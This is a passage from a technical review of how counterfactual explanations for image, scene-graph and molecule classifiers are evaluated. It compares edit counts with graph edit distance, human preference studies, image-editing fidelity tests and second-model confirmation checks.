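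Most of the reduction in edits came from the classifier's attributions. When Zhang and colleagues added the weights and the new search order to the region-swap method without the mask, the average number of edits for ResNet-50 on bird photographs fell from 3.2 to 2.9. Adding the mask lowered it to 2.8. The filter can also be too strict. In a separate test, lowering the cut-off from one half to one tenth reduced the number of counterfactuals found from 4,407 to 2,413.

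A semantic cost measures how different two scenes are to a person. An attribution weight shows which parts of a picture support the classifier's present decision, provided that the attribution map is accurate. For the grey cube, the semantic cost of a new colour is low, while an accurate attribution would give the cube's colour a high weight. Both values are correct, but neither can replace the other because they measure different things.

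Filandrianos and colleagues score an edit by dividing the change in the classifier's output by the edit's semantic cost. An edit with a semantic cost of 4 that changes the output by 0.8 scores 0.2, which is better than the 0.15 for an edit with a cost of 2 that changes the output by 0.3. But an edit with a cost of 2 that changes the output by 0.4 also scores 0.2, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell a drastic edit with a strong effect from a slight edit with a weaker one.

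## Experiments where count and cost disagree, and what people prefer

The cat and worker ant examples show that an edit count and a semantic cost can disagree, which matters only if it also happens with real pictures. *Structure Your Data*, in which Dimitriou and colleagues introduced the graph-based method, reports both measures for explanations of bird photographs and everyday scenes. In both collections, the two measures rank some methods differently. Most of the gaps are small, and the paper reports the averages without any measure of spread.

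### Three methods and one calculation

The bird experiment used 422 photographs from the dataset of 200 species described earlier, with ResNet-50 as the classifier. For each bird, the explanation's target was the species that the classifier most often confuses it with. The graphs are fairly large, with 28.5 nodes and 27.5 edges on average, because each bird is linked to its parts and each part to its attributes.

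For everyday scenes, Dimitriou and colleagues drew two subsets of 500 pictures from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 108,000 pictures with scene graphs made by people. In the dense subset, chosen for its many relations, the average graph has 7.3 nodes and 9.0 edges. In the random subset, the average graph has 14.6 nodes and 8.8 edges, and 3.4 of the nodes have no edges. Visual Genome doesn't sort its pictures into classes, so they labelled the pictures using a classifier trained to recognise places, such as kitchens and bedrooms.

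The graph-based method uses a neural network to turn each graph into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The network starts from word embeddings of the node labels and combines each node with its neighbours. It is trained on pairs of graphs to make the squared distance between their vectors match their GED, calculated with edit costs based on WordNet links and a bipartite approximation. To explain a decision, the method retrieves the graph from another class whose vector is closest in direction to the original's.

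Dimitriou and colleagues counted edits the same way for every method. They computed a low-cost edit path from the original picture to the one the method had retrieved, then counted the edits on that path. The count and the GED therefore come from the same path.

This calculation puts the region-swap method at a disadvantage. The method's explanations for ResNet-50 consist of 3.2 swapped cells on average, but the calculation counts every annotated difference between two whole photographs. Vandenhende and colleagues pick source pictures at random from the other class, without matching them to the original as a whole, because the method needs only a few useful regions from them.

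### Two methods change places on the birds

The table gives the averages for the bird photographs. The last column is the mean GED divided by the mean number of edits.

| Method | Node edits | Edge edits | All edits | GED | GED per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-swap | 8.43 | 4.70 | 13.13 | 257.20 | 19.6 |
| Set-based | 8.07 | 3.66 | 11.73 | 263.80 | 22.5 |
| Graph-based | 6.16 | 4.34 | 10.50 | 211.69 | 20.2 |

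The graph-based method ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other two depends on the measure. The set-based method needs 11% fewer edits than the region-swap method, but its average edit cost is 15% higher, which gives it a higher GED.

The set-based method makes fewer node edits and fewer edge edits, so it would have the lower total cost whatever the fixed cost per node edit and per edge edit. The reversal must therefore come from a higher average cost for its individual edits. The examples suggest that some of these edits added or deleted whole parts, which has a higher cost than exchanging one attribute for a similar one. When the original was a Rusty Blackbird and the target a Brewer Blackbird, the set-based method retrieved one picture with additional birds and another that showed only part of the bird. The region-swap method partly avoided these mistakes, and Dimitriou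 and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to visual features such as zoom.

The graph-based method has a lower GED than the region-swap method entirely because it makes fewer edits. Its edits have a slightly higher average cost, so its advantage is 18% by GED but 20% by a plain edit count. Lower-cost edits contribute to its lead only in the comparison with the set-based method.

The reversal could be due to chance. The two GED averages differ by 6.6, or less than 3%, and Dimitriou and colleagues give no standard deviations or confidence intervals for the edits or the GED. If each of the 422 birds served once as the original, the gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the differences for individual birds had a standard deviation below about 69.

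### What the size of a GED means

A typical edit on the bird photographs costs about 20, which is high for a count of WordNet links, given that deleting a dog costs 8. Dimitriou and colleagues state no scaling factor that would explain this. Also, many of the bird attributes are adjectives, such as "striped", while WordNet's "is a kind of" links cover only nouns and verbs. Some other rule may therefore have set part of these costs.

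On the everyday scenes, the average cost is only about 10 per edit. Dimitriou and colleagues had expected the opposite, because everyday scenes contain more varied concepts than pictures of birds. The birds have the highest GED because their edits have a higher average cost. Dimitriou and colleagues attribute it to a higher number of edits, but their graph-based method needed an average of 10.5 edits for a bird, 12.1 for a dense scene and 19.7 for a random one. GEDs from different collections are therefore not comparable, even when the same researchers calculated them.

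### A smaller reversal on everyday scenes

The graph-based and set-based methods usually retrieve the same picture for everyday scenes. They did so for 75% of the dense subset and 73% of the random one, so their average edit counts over all pictures are almost equal. In the dense subset, the set-based method averaged 12.20 edits and the graph-based method 12.11. In the random subset, the averages were 19.67 and 19.72, respectively.

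The next table covers only the pictures where the two methods chose differently, about 125 in the dense subset and 135 in the random one.

| Subset and method | Node edits | Edge edits | All edits | GED | GED per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, set-based | 4.73 | 7.65 | 12.38 | 128.67 | 10.4 |
| Dense, graph-based | 5.07 | 6.96 | 12.03 | 122.41 | 10.2 |
| Random, set-based | 11.96 | 7.48 | 19.44 | 186.77 | 9.6 |
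| Random, graph-based | 12.37 | 7.52 | 19.89 | 180.67 | 9.1 |

On the dense subset, count and cost agree: the graph-based method makes fewer edits and has a lower GED. On the random subset, it makes 2% more edits, but its GED is 3% lower. As with the birds, node and edge edits differ in the same direction, with the graph-based method making more of each. Its lower GED must therefore come from lower-cost edits within each kind.

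The difference in edits is too small to support a strong conclusion. With 135 pictures, a gap of 0.45 edits would be significant at the 5% level only if the differences between the two methods' choices had a standard deviation below about 2.7 edits, which seems low when each choice needs about 20. The averages are also slightly inconsistent. A gap of 0.45 in 27% of the pictures should average out to 0.12 over the whole subset, but the reported gap is 0.05.

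Some individual choices are more informative than the averages. For a picture of a surfer riding a board, the graph-based method retrieved another man on a board in the water, while the set-based method retrieved a man holding his board and attached to it by a cord. In another example, the graph-based method took account of how toppings relate to the food beneath them and retrieved a pizza, while the set-based method retrieved a picture with similar ingredients, such as bread and sausage. Dimitriou and colleagues concede that on the random subset, which has fewer relations to use, a larger number of similar objects gives a better counterfactual than a similar structure does.

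Relations add even less when every graph has the same simple shape, as in the experiment with cough recordings. There, the graph-based and set-based methods reached the same conclusions about a COVID-19 classifier. The most frequent edits for changing a negative result to a positive one involved sneezing and a runny nose. Edits that changed the patient from male to female were also common, 68% as frequent as the sneezing edits, and showed a gender bias that the set-based method had already found.

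### Similar counts with very different costs

Much larger gaps appear in *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, where Dimitriou and colleagues compared 20 ways of retrieving counterfactuals from Visual Genome. Three were networks trained on GED, including the graph-based method's network, which they call the supervised GCN. Twelve were graph autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct graphs without using GED. The other five were graph kernels, which are fixed formulas for comparing graph structure. The table shows one or two of each kind.

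| Model | Dense: edits | Dense: GED | Random: edits | Random: GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 15.3 | 105.2 | 24.2 | 159.4 |
| Autoencoder GFA GIN | 15.6 | 129.9 | 25.1 | 201.0 |
| Autoencoder GAE GAT | 17.4 | 144.0 | 23.4 | 197.6 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 16.9 | 130.1 | 25.4 | 192.8 |

On the dense subset, GFA GIN ranks second of 20 models on edit count, only 0.4 edits behind the supervised GCN, but its GED is 23% higher than the GCN's. On the random subset, GAE GAT has the lowest edit count but a GED 24% above that of the supervised GCN. The three networks trained on GED have the three lowest GEDs on the random subset, but rank only fourth, fifth and eleventh on edit count. Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that edit counts are of limited use unless one also considers the cost of the edits.

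One of their examples shows that two images can have similar structures but completely different subjects. The original shows a dog with a teddy bear wearing a bow. The supervised network retrieved a dog with a different toy, while an autoencoder retrieved a teddy bear with a bow but no dog. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel retrieved a train, whose graph had a similar star shape, with one central object linked to several others. This kept the topological change small but preserved nothing a person would recognise.

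Even the edit counts are hard to compare between the two papers. For the dense subset, both report about 4.9 node edits with the supervised GCN, but *Structure Your Data* reports 7.2 edge edits and the later comparison reports 10.3. The later comparison used slightly better scene labels, which may have changed which images qualified as counterfactuals. But the node counts are nearly identical, so it is more likely that the researchers counted edge edits differently.

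Count and cost can also disagree when the inputs are already graphs. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) introduces XPlore, a method for explaining graph neural networks that can change node features as well as edges. Its counterfactuals generally have a high GED but score well on a separate measure of semantic similarity to the original. Here GED makes the changes look large, which can happen whenever its edit costs don't reflect meaning.

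### A network scored on what it learned

The graph-based method has an advantage in any comparison based on GED, because its network learned to approximate GED. The set-based method minimises a related cost, and the region-swap method has a different objective. A low average GED therefore shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are better.

The overlap between training and testing makes the problem worse. Dimitriou and colleagues trained the network for the birds on about 50,000 of the 88,831 possible pairs of graphs, and the networks for the scenes on about 70,000 of 124,750, then tested them on the same graphs. For more than half of the pairs, the training data therefore included the same distance that was later used to evaluate the network's choice. The networks' success on these collections doesn't show how well they would do with new pictures.

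Even with this help, the network found the picture with the lowest GED for only 19% of the birds, 25% of the dense scenes and 21% of the random scenes. The lowest-GED picture was among its first four choices for 49% of the birds. The set-based method, which was never trained on GED, found the lowest-GED picture about as often as the network, for 25% of the dense scenes and 20% of the random ones.

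On the birds, the set-based and region-swap methods each found the lowest-GED picture only 2% of the time. If the target species had about 60 photographs, as is typical of this dataset, picking one at random would succeed about 1.7% of the time. The reversal is therefore between two methods that find the lowest-GED picture about as often as random choice would.

Dimitriou and colleagues give several reasons for using GED as the standard. *Choose your Data Wisely* had already defined explanations in terms of it. GED depends only on what the annotations mean, accounts for both objects and relations, and always gives the same answer for the same graphs. It also applies to methods with different units, which they needed because the region-swap method works with rectangular areas and the others with concepts. They consider GED accepted in the field and treat comparisons with other measures as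 outside their paper's scope.

These are good reasons to want a common measure, and the last is the strongest, since swapped cells and changed concepts cannot be compared directly. But a common measure may consistently reward the wrong thing. In one example, the original photograph shows a Parakeet Auklet with no visible leg or tail. The graph-based method retrieved a Least Auklet whose graph also lacks these parts, while the region-swap method's picture included them. Dimitriou and colleagues count this match in favour of their method, but it may have more to do with how two photographers framed their pictures than with any difference between the species.

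The network also saved only 3.7 hours on the bird graphs, since training it took 9.1 hours and calculating every distance took 12.8. Once trained, it retrieved counterfactuals in a fraction of a second, but only for graphs in its training collection. For a collection this small, the researchers could have used the lowest-GED pictures, which would also have provided the baseline that their averages lack. Without the lowest attainable GED, a reader cannot tell how close 211.69 is to the best possible result.

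### What people preferred

Dimitriou and colleagues extended this survey to the graph-based method, again with 33 participants, all software engineering students aged 19 to 25 who knew nothing about bird species. Each screen showed a photograph of a bird and two counterfactuals in random order, one from the graph-based method and one from a competing method. Participants could choose either counterfactual or answer "can't tell".

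| Rival method | Preferred graph-based | Preferred rival | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based | 48.86% | 19.32% | 31.82% |
| Region-swap | 48.42% | 26.27% | 25.31% |

Dimitriou and colleagues report that both results are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.003 for the set-based method and less than one in ten million for the region-swap method. The percentages and p-values fit 88 judgements in the first row (43, 17 and 28) and 316 in the second (153, 83 and 80), if the test assumed that all three answers were equally likely. That baseline is odd, because there is little reason to expect exactly a third of the answers to be "can't tell". It makes more sense to look only at people who had a preference. They favoured the graph-based method 72% of the time against the set-based method and 65% of the time against the region-swap method. If the judgements were independent, chance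 would produce a split at least as uneven as 43 to 17 only about once in a thousand trials.

The answers were probably not independent, because participants could judge as many pictures as they liked and a few students may have supplied a large share. The preference for the graph-based method is still large enough to take seriously. It was measured on bird photographs, with judges who don't know birds, and against a version of the set-based method that used no relations.

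The survey also indirectly tests whether people's preferences agree with the count or the cost. The count ranks the set-based method ahead of the region-swap method, and GED ranks it behind. People who had a preference chose the region-swap method over the graph-based method 35% of the time, and the set-based method over the graph-based method 28% of the time. This order matches the GED ranking, but with only 60 such judgements for the set-based method, the seven-point difference is about one standard error, so it is almost no evidence for either measure.

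A direct test would show people two counterfactuals for the same picture, one with fewer edits and one with a lower total cost, and ask which is closer to the original. The survey instead compared methods, and the graph-based method had both fewer edits and a lower total cost. Its success with the participants therefore doesn't show whether edit counts or semantic costs better match people's judgments. The participants also saw photographs without any list of edits, so they may have responded to colour, pose or background, which the semantic costs were not meant to capture.

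### What people learned

The second experiment tested whether explanations can teach people to tell two classes apart. Participants first saw unlabelled photographs of birds from two species, called only A and B. They then studied examples of the changes that turn A into B, and finally sorted the photographs they had seen at the start. The procedure comes from Vandenhende and colleagues, who used it to test the region-swap method.

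Seventeen participants studied pairs of photographs with their scene graphs, in which green nodes marked additions, red nodes deletions and blue nodes substitutions. They classified 93.88% of the test photographs correctly. The other sixteen studied only the graphs and never saw a labelled photograph, but still classified 89.28% correctly. For the region-swap method, Dimitriou and colleagues cite the 82.1% accuracy from the earlier study.

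The comparison between 93.88% and 82.1% is unfair. In the earlier study, participants saw the regions chosen by the region-swap method, with the rest of the bird blurred. Participants in the new study saw whole photographs, which might have taught them the difference between two species without any explanation. The experiment had no group that studied the photographs without the graphs, so it can't show how much the edits contributed.

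The result for people who saw only graphs is more impressive. They had to learn from words such as "beak", "shape" and "cone", then recognise these features in photographs. They started with no knowledge of the species and the test offered only two answers, so guessing would have given about 50%. The edits evidently taught them something useful. The seven-point lead over the region-swap method is less certain, because the two methods were tested on different people in separate studies, and one group had only 16 members.

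These scores also cannot show whether edits should have semantic costs. Participants saw the edits but not their costs, and none of them studied a set of explanations chosen for the lowest count. People might even learn more from an explanation with unnecessary edits than from a shorter one if the additional edits name features that distinguish the species.

The experiment works only where people don't already know the answer. Dimitriou and colleagues give the example of a collection in which the bedrooms contain televisions and the kitchens don't. The explanations would repeatedly include adding a television, but people would ignore this and recognise a bedroom from experience. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations of everyday scenes are good, although the reversal between count and cost on the random subset involves those scenes.

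### When people choose the higher GED

*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, April 2026) is a framework that combines three levels of description: plain sets of concepts, sets of sets that include relations, and full graphs. For graphs, it can use either a network trained on GED or an autoencoder that needs no distances and can handle new inputs. The paper tested the counterfactuals these networks retrieved against the usual standard, the counterfactuals with the lowest exact GED, using surveys of people and judgements by large vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. The retrieved counterfactuals were semantically equivalent to the lowest-GED ones, and the judges often preferred them.

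When the two pictures differ, the retrieved one has an equal or higher GED, because the other has the lowest GED available. Unless their GEDs are tied, people who prefer the retrieved picture are choosing the one that is worse by GED. If the cost captured everything people care about, they would always like the lowest-GED picture at least as much as the retrieved one.

Several things could explain why it doesn't. Many candidates may have almost the same GED, so the order of the closest few could depend on an extra link in WordNet or a part that an annotator overlooked. The network in *Structure Your Data* also starts from word embeddings, which contain information about how people use words that a hierarchy lacks. If the newer networks do the same, some of their departures from GED may correct errors in its edit costs. People also look at the photographs themselves, so they may prefer an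 image that resembles the original in ways that no scene graph records.

The network finds the lowest-GED bird only 19% of the time. The other 81% count as errors, but given this result, people might consider many of those pictures just as close or closer. A method that scored 100% would always choose the lowest-GED picture, and so might lose some of the pictures that people prefer. Similarly, when the difference in average GED is small, such as the gap of 6.1 on the random scenes, people could easily see no difference or prefer the pictures with the higher GED.

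The judges preferred some pictures with a higher GED, but those pictures didn't necessarily have fewer edits, so their preferences don't show that the edit count is a better standard. GED may still be a good guide when the differences are large, as between a dog with a different toy and a train. It can reasonably be used to discard distant candidates, but choosing among the last few requires asking the people who will use the explanation.

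## Whether the edits explain the model

Fidelity depends on how an explanation relates to the model. Edit counts and semantic costs cannot show this, because they only compare two inputs. Graph edit distance, for example, is calculated from two graphs and an edit cost function, without using the model. People can likewise judge which of two pictures is closer to the original, but they cannot see which difference the classifier responded to.

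Two classifiers can both label one photograph "wild animal" and another "domestic animal", even if one relies on the background and the other on the animal's shape. A retrieval method would give both classifiers the same counterfactual and the same edits. If the only edit is to replace a forest with a bedroom, it describes the first classifier correctly but not the second. The edit count and cost are the same for both classifiers, so neither figure can measure fidelity.

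The classifier's labels determine which pictures qualify as counterfactuals. But if the retrieved picture differs from the original in ten ways and the classifier used only one of them, the explanation lists all ten without marking that one. Retrieving a closer picture shortens the list but doesn't solve this problem, and the edit the classifier used may be the one with the lowest cost.

### From forest to bedroom

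The forest and bedroom example comes from *Choose your Data Wisely*, where the animal in each picture is annotated only as "animal". If the first picture shows a wolf and the second a cat, the classifier may have responded to the kind of animal, and the explanation could not reveal this because the annotator didn't record it.

Dervakos and colleagues write that their framework guarantees an optimal flip rate. That guarantee applies to the retrieved photograph of the bedroom, not to the original photograph with the forest replaced, which they admit they cannot produce and test.

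They suggest that a user who reads this explanation could show the classifier photographs of wild animals in bedrooms and see whether it calls them domestic. If it does, a bedroom or something that usually comes with one, such as indoor lighting, is enough to mislead the classifier. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong. However, the test uses different photographs from the original, and pictures of wolves in bedrooms are hard to find.

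### Applying the edits and undoing them

A more direct test applies all the edits to the original input and runs the model again. If the decision stays the same, the edits do not explain it, however low their count or cost. If the decision changes, the tester undoes one edit at a time, keeping the others, and reruns the model. If undoing an edit restores the original decision, that edit was necessary for the change, given the others.

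For ten edits, this takes 11 queries, but it can give the wrong answer when two edits are each sufficient. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "domestic animal" whenever it contains a bedroom or a collar, and the explanation adds both. Undoing either edit leaves the other in place, so the decision doesn't change back, and by this test neither edit was necessary.

The tester can avoid this by leaving out each unnecessary edit before trying the next, until every remaining edit is necessary. The final list will contain either the bedroom or the collar, depending on which the tester tried to remove first. Testing every combination would reveal both, but ten edits have 1,024 combinations. Villia and colleagues' minimality score summarises this exhaustive test.

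Several different edits can also each be enough to change how a classifier labels a photograph. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) gives the example of editing a picture so that the classifier's label changes from "jay" to "bulbul". Restricting the edits to one region or another produced two different explanations of the same switch. An edit that passes the test is therefore one way to change the decision, but may not be the only one.

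Testers can change a loan application or a graph exactly as the explanation specifies. To test an explanation of a model's output for a photograph, they need a program that can edit the image, for example by removing a car from a street and filling in what was behind it.

### Carrying out the edits on photographs

V-CECE, the system of Spanos and colleagues, performs this test with an image editor. It retrieves the semantically closest picture from the other class and uses WordNet to calculate the lowest-cost edits. One program locates the object to change, and the image generator Stable Diffusion repaints that area. The classifier labels the new picture after each edit, and the process stops when the label changes or no edits remain.

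In the main experiment, classifiers sorted pictures taken from cars, from the BDD100K collection, into "stop" and "move". Spanos and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), a vision transformer (Swin), and several versions of Claude, which they asked to label the pictures. They tried three orders for the edits. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the next edit after looking at the current picture. The second began with the edits that most often separated the two classes. The third applied this ranking to the edits proposed for each picture.

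Thirty-one people then looked at some of the resulting sequences, marked the step at which they thought the label should change, and said whether the picture was free of severe visual faults. The table's second column gives the range of averages across the three orders, and the other columns cover only the sequences in the survey.

| Classifier | Edits until flip, all pictures | Edits until flip, survey | Step people chose | Visually correct |
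|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 4.77–5.37 | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.91–5.86 | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 3.76–4.10 | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 4.71–5.35 | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.13–3.21 | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.44–3.10 | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.03–3.47 | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3.78–4.37 | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

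Most of the conventional classifiers needed more edits than the Claude models, but the groups overlap. Over all the pictures, EfficientNet needed about as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The sequences also differed between classifiers, and people thought more edits were needed in the DenseNet sequences than in those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is therefore fairer to compare each classifier with the people who saw the same pictures. The conventional classifiers changed their predictions 3.0 to 5.1 edits later than people thought they should, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 edits later for the Claude models.

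This comparison is biased because each sequence ended when the classifier flipped, so a participant who wanted more edits could only answer that the label had not changed. The survey could therefore detect only flips that came too late, not too early. The surveyed sequences also seem atypical for some classifiers. EfficientNet, for example, needed about six edits in the survey but about four across all the pictures.

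In one example, a car blocks the road, and the first edit removes it. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then changed the label from "stop" to "move", but DenseNet didn't switch until after the sixth edit. By then the editor had also removed a building and a stretch of pavement and had left a halo in the picture. Removing the car is a small edit that makes sense to people, but it doesn't explain DenseNet's decision about this picture. On their project page, Spanos and colleagues describe the final image as an adversarial example.

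When the edits came from the retrieved picture, DenseNet kept its original label for 11% to 15% of the pictures, even after the last edit. Spanos and colleagues write that applying the complete set of edits guarantees a change of class, but that is true only of the retrieved picture. The edited picture matches the retrieved picture's list of objects but can still differ from it in everything the list leaves out.

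### How many of the listed edits were needed

A second experiment used the random subset of Visual Genome, the everyday scenes from the previous section. For a ResNet-18 classifier, the set-based and graph-based methods list about 12 edits per picture. This figure apparently excludes edits to relations, since Dimitriou and colleagues counted almost 20 edits with relations included. When Spanos and colleagues carried out edits one at a time, the classifier's prediction changed after about 2.5 edits. If the two sets of edits are comparable, almost four-fifths of the listed edits were unnecessary.

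The list for a whole class shrinks even more. For pictures that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled "bedroom", the set-based method found 121 edits with some importance for changing the label, while V-CECE found 12.

V-CECE stops when the classifier's decision first changes and doesn't undo earlier edits. If the decision changes at the third edit, that edit may have been enough by itself, or all three may have been necessary. The average of 2.5 is thus an upper limit on how many of the applied edits were necessary, and it doesn't show which ones were.

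The gap between the two kinds of classifier also disappears in this experiment. ResNet-18 needed about 2.5 edits, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed between 2.7 and 3.0. The gap on the driving pictures therefore doesn't come from a general difference between convolutional networks and vision-language models.

### The image editor as a rival cause

Spanos and colleagues conclude that convolutional classifiers do not use the concepts people use, but the image editor could also produce their results. It might remove a car badly and leave a shape that DenseNet still classifies as a car, in which case DenseNet would be right to keep the label "stop". Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that large objects are hard to remove, and one of their examples has a visible fault where a big car used to be. The faults also build up with each edit, so the late flip might be a response to the damage rather than to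 any object.

The second possibility has some support in the survey, where participants found severe faults in 40% of the DenseNet pictures and about two-thirds of those for ConvNeXt. The classifiers' confidence also tended to fall as the number of edits grew. But while accumulated damage can explain why DenseNet's prediction eventually flipped, it can't explain why it didn't flip when the car disappeared at the first step.

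Claude had other advantages. Its prompt asked whether the car had to stop or move given its surroundings, and told it to "pay attention to the semantics that define each class", while DenseNet relied only on its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also decided where to place new objects and what should appear behind removed ones, so it was labelling pictures it had helped to design. Its role in ordering the edits probably mattered less, because it needed 3.10 edits when it chose the order and 2.44 when the edits followed the ranking.

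A control would help to separate these causes. The editor could repaint an equally large area without removing anything, or remove an object unrelated to stopping. If DenseNet's prediction flipped just as often, the repainting would be responsible. Spanos and colleagues don't report such a control.

Another check is to repeat the edits with a different program. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) does this in a study of which objects matter most to people's and models' descriptions of a scene. The paper notes that when an editing program removes an object, it fills the space with what it predicts belongs there and may alter other parts of the picture. When a second program removed the same objects, producing 1,306 new scenes, the models still relied more than people on an object's size and position, and less on whether it was a person. That result therefore doesn't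 depend on one editing program, but nobody has shown the same for the late flips of DenseNet.

### Molecules and a second opinion

With molecules, testers can avoid repainting, because a program can change an atom or a bond exactly. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) used this in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, where they tested five published methods and their own against the same classifiers. They replace the single edit count with three scores:

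edge sparsity = 1 − (edges removed + edges added) / edges in the original

node sparsity = 1 − nodes with a changed type / all nodes

edge-type sparsity = 1 − kept edges with a changed type / kept edges

Each score is 1 when that part of the graph is unchanged, and edge sparsity cannot fall below 0. If an explanation removes two of a molecule's 20 bonds and adds one, its edge sparsity is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.

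They also train a second model to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and call a flip confirmed if the second model also puts the changed graph in the desired class. The confirmed flip rate is the share of all inputs with a confirmed flip. The idea is that a small edit may exploit an accident in one model's weights that a second model is unlikely to share.

The next table shows the results for Mutagenicity, the dataset of molecules that do or do not damage DNA. The last column gives the share of inputs with a confirmed flip that is also a chemically valid molecule. GDCE-I, Bechtoldt and Bender's own method, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs.

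| Method | Flip rate | Confirmed flip rate | Edge sparsity | Node sparsity | Confirmed and valid molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.622 | 0.510 | 0.396 | – | 0.508 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688 | 0.558 | 0.000 | – | 0.002 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.586 | 0.613 | – | 0.050 |
| UCExplainer | 0.158 | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.088 |
| D4Explainer | 0.138 | 0.132 | 0.597 | – | 0.120 |
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.657 | 0.892 | 0.744 |

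UCExplainer has a perfect edge score because it altered atoms and changed no edges. Ranking the methods by edge edits alone would put it first, although it flipped only 15.8% of the decisions. The classifier represents an atom's type, such as carbon or nitrogen, as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the type. UCExplainer returned lists with several entries active at once, which describe no atom and did not appear in the classifier's training data.

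Bechtoldt and Bender converted each list to the nearest legal type before calculating any score. After conversion, about a quarter of the atoms still had a different type from the original, and most decisions did not flip. Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2026), who introduced the method in *Unified counterfactual explainer for graph neural networks*, describe its changes as realistic and as the minimum needed to flip a prediction. Users can limit the values the method may assign, but a limit on each entry would still allow an atom to be both carbon and nitrogen.

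XPlore has a different weakness. It flipped 92.2% of the decisions, but the second model confirmed only 58.6%, so more than a third of its flips depended on the particular classifier. Only 5% of the inputs got a confirmed flip that was also a possible molecule. *Beyond Edge Deletion*, which introduced XPlore, reports better validity and fidelity than earlier methods. It leaves the link with model robustness to future work, and the confirmed flip rate tests part of that link.

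The size of an explanation can also depend heavily on the classifier. When Bechtoldt and Bender replaced the classifier from the C2Explainer paper with their own, the method's edge edits rose from 8% of the original edge count to 139%, which is why its edge sparsity is 0. A small explanation may therefore reflect a classifier whose predictions flip easily as much as a good method.

Bechtoldt and Bender also made GDCE-I's edits smaller by steering the generator more strongly towards the desired class. From the weakest setting to the strongest, edge sparsity rose from 0.606 to 0.726 and the flip rate from 0.740 to 0.998. The share of flips that the second model confirmed fell from 94.4% to 89.6%. This fall is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that smaller edits are less faithful, but making the edits smaller clearly did not raise the share confirmed.

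### Checks against a known answer

Benzene, another dataset in the same paper, allows a stricter check because a molecule belongs to the positive class exactly when it contains a benzene ring. One of the classifiers labelled every test molecule correctly, so a good explanation should create or destroy such a ring. GDCE-I changed the decision for 94.8% of the molecules. In three-quarters of these cases, it replaced an atom in the ring without adding or removing any edges, so the edge count would be zero.

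Of the counterfactuals that were valid molecules, 86.4% created or destroyed a benzene ring as required. This is good evidence that these edits changed what the classifier used, but it covers only a minority of the counterfactuals, because most were not valid molecules.

The corresponding result for Mutagenicity is less convincing. Chemists know that a nitro group attached to a benzene ring often makes a molecule mutagenic, and the classifier predicted "mutagenic" for 94.6% of the molecules with this structure. GDCE-I altered the structure in 93.0% of its explanations for such molecules. But across the whole dataset, it changes about 11% of the atom types, and its edge edits amount to 34% of the edges. If half of the edge edits are deletions and all the edits fall at random, they would also alter some part of the structure, which has nine atoms and nine bonds, about 93% of the time. Real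 edits probably cluster, which would lower this estimate, but the observed 93.0% still needs a comparison with random edits before it can count as evidence of fidelity.

### What a second model can confirm

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduced the second-model check for pictures in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They argue that research has concentrated too much on small changes and realistic images. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the label may be a mixture of faint changes to unrelated pixels. They would prefer one clear change to the mouth, even if it is larger.

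To test the check, the researchers deliberately added a small mark resembling a copyright tag to photographs of faces, so that it tended to appear with smiles, and trained a classifier on these pictures. They then used four methods to explain the classifier's decisions. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the explanations to correct the training data, and the researchers measured how much this reduced errors on pictures without the misleading pattern.

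| Method | Flip rate | Flips confirmed | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |

Ranking the four methods by confirmed flips gives the same order as ranking them by usefulness, while the flip rate would have put DiME second. With four methods, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the check measures something that matters in practice. SCE, which Bender and colleagues designed, also has an advantage because it searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. Its results have already worked on one copy before they are tested on another.

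Some reports of flaws can pass the check, because the second model learns to reproduce the first one's answers and can acquire a mistaken rule that affects many of them. Bender and colleagues found that their method could change the classifier's answer from "blond" to "not blond" by altering features associated with a person's sex, which suggests that the classifier relied on those features. The second model confirmed 97.8% of the method's flips on this task.

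The check can wrongly reject an explanation that reveals a flaw peculiar to one model. Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan whenever the stated income is exactly £31,415, because of an accident in its training. The counterfactual "state an income of £31,415" accurately describes how the classifier behaves. A second model trained on the classifier's answers to ordinary applications would probably not learn this quirk, so the check would count the explanation as adversarial. An auditor looking for faults in the classifier would then lose an important finding.

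The rejection follows from how Bender and colleagues define fidelity: a faithful explanation shows how the model's output varies over a wide range of inputs and leaves out local irregularities. This definition suits someone who wants to know what the model has learned in general, but finding out what the model will do with a particular input requires the plain flip rate. An unconfirmed flip is still a correct answer to that question.

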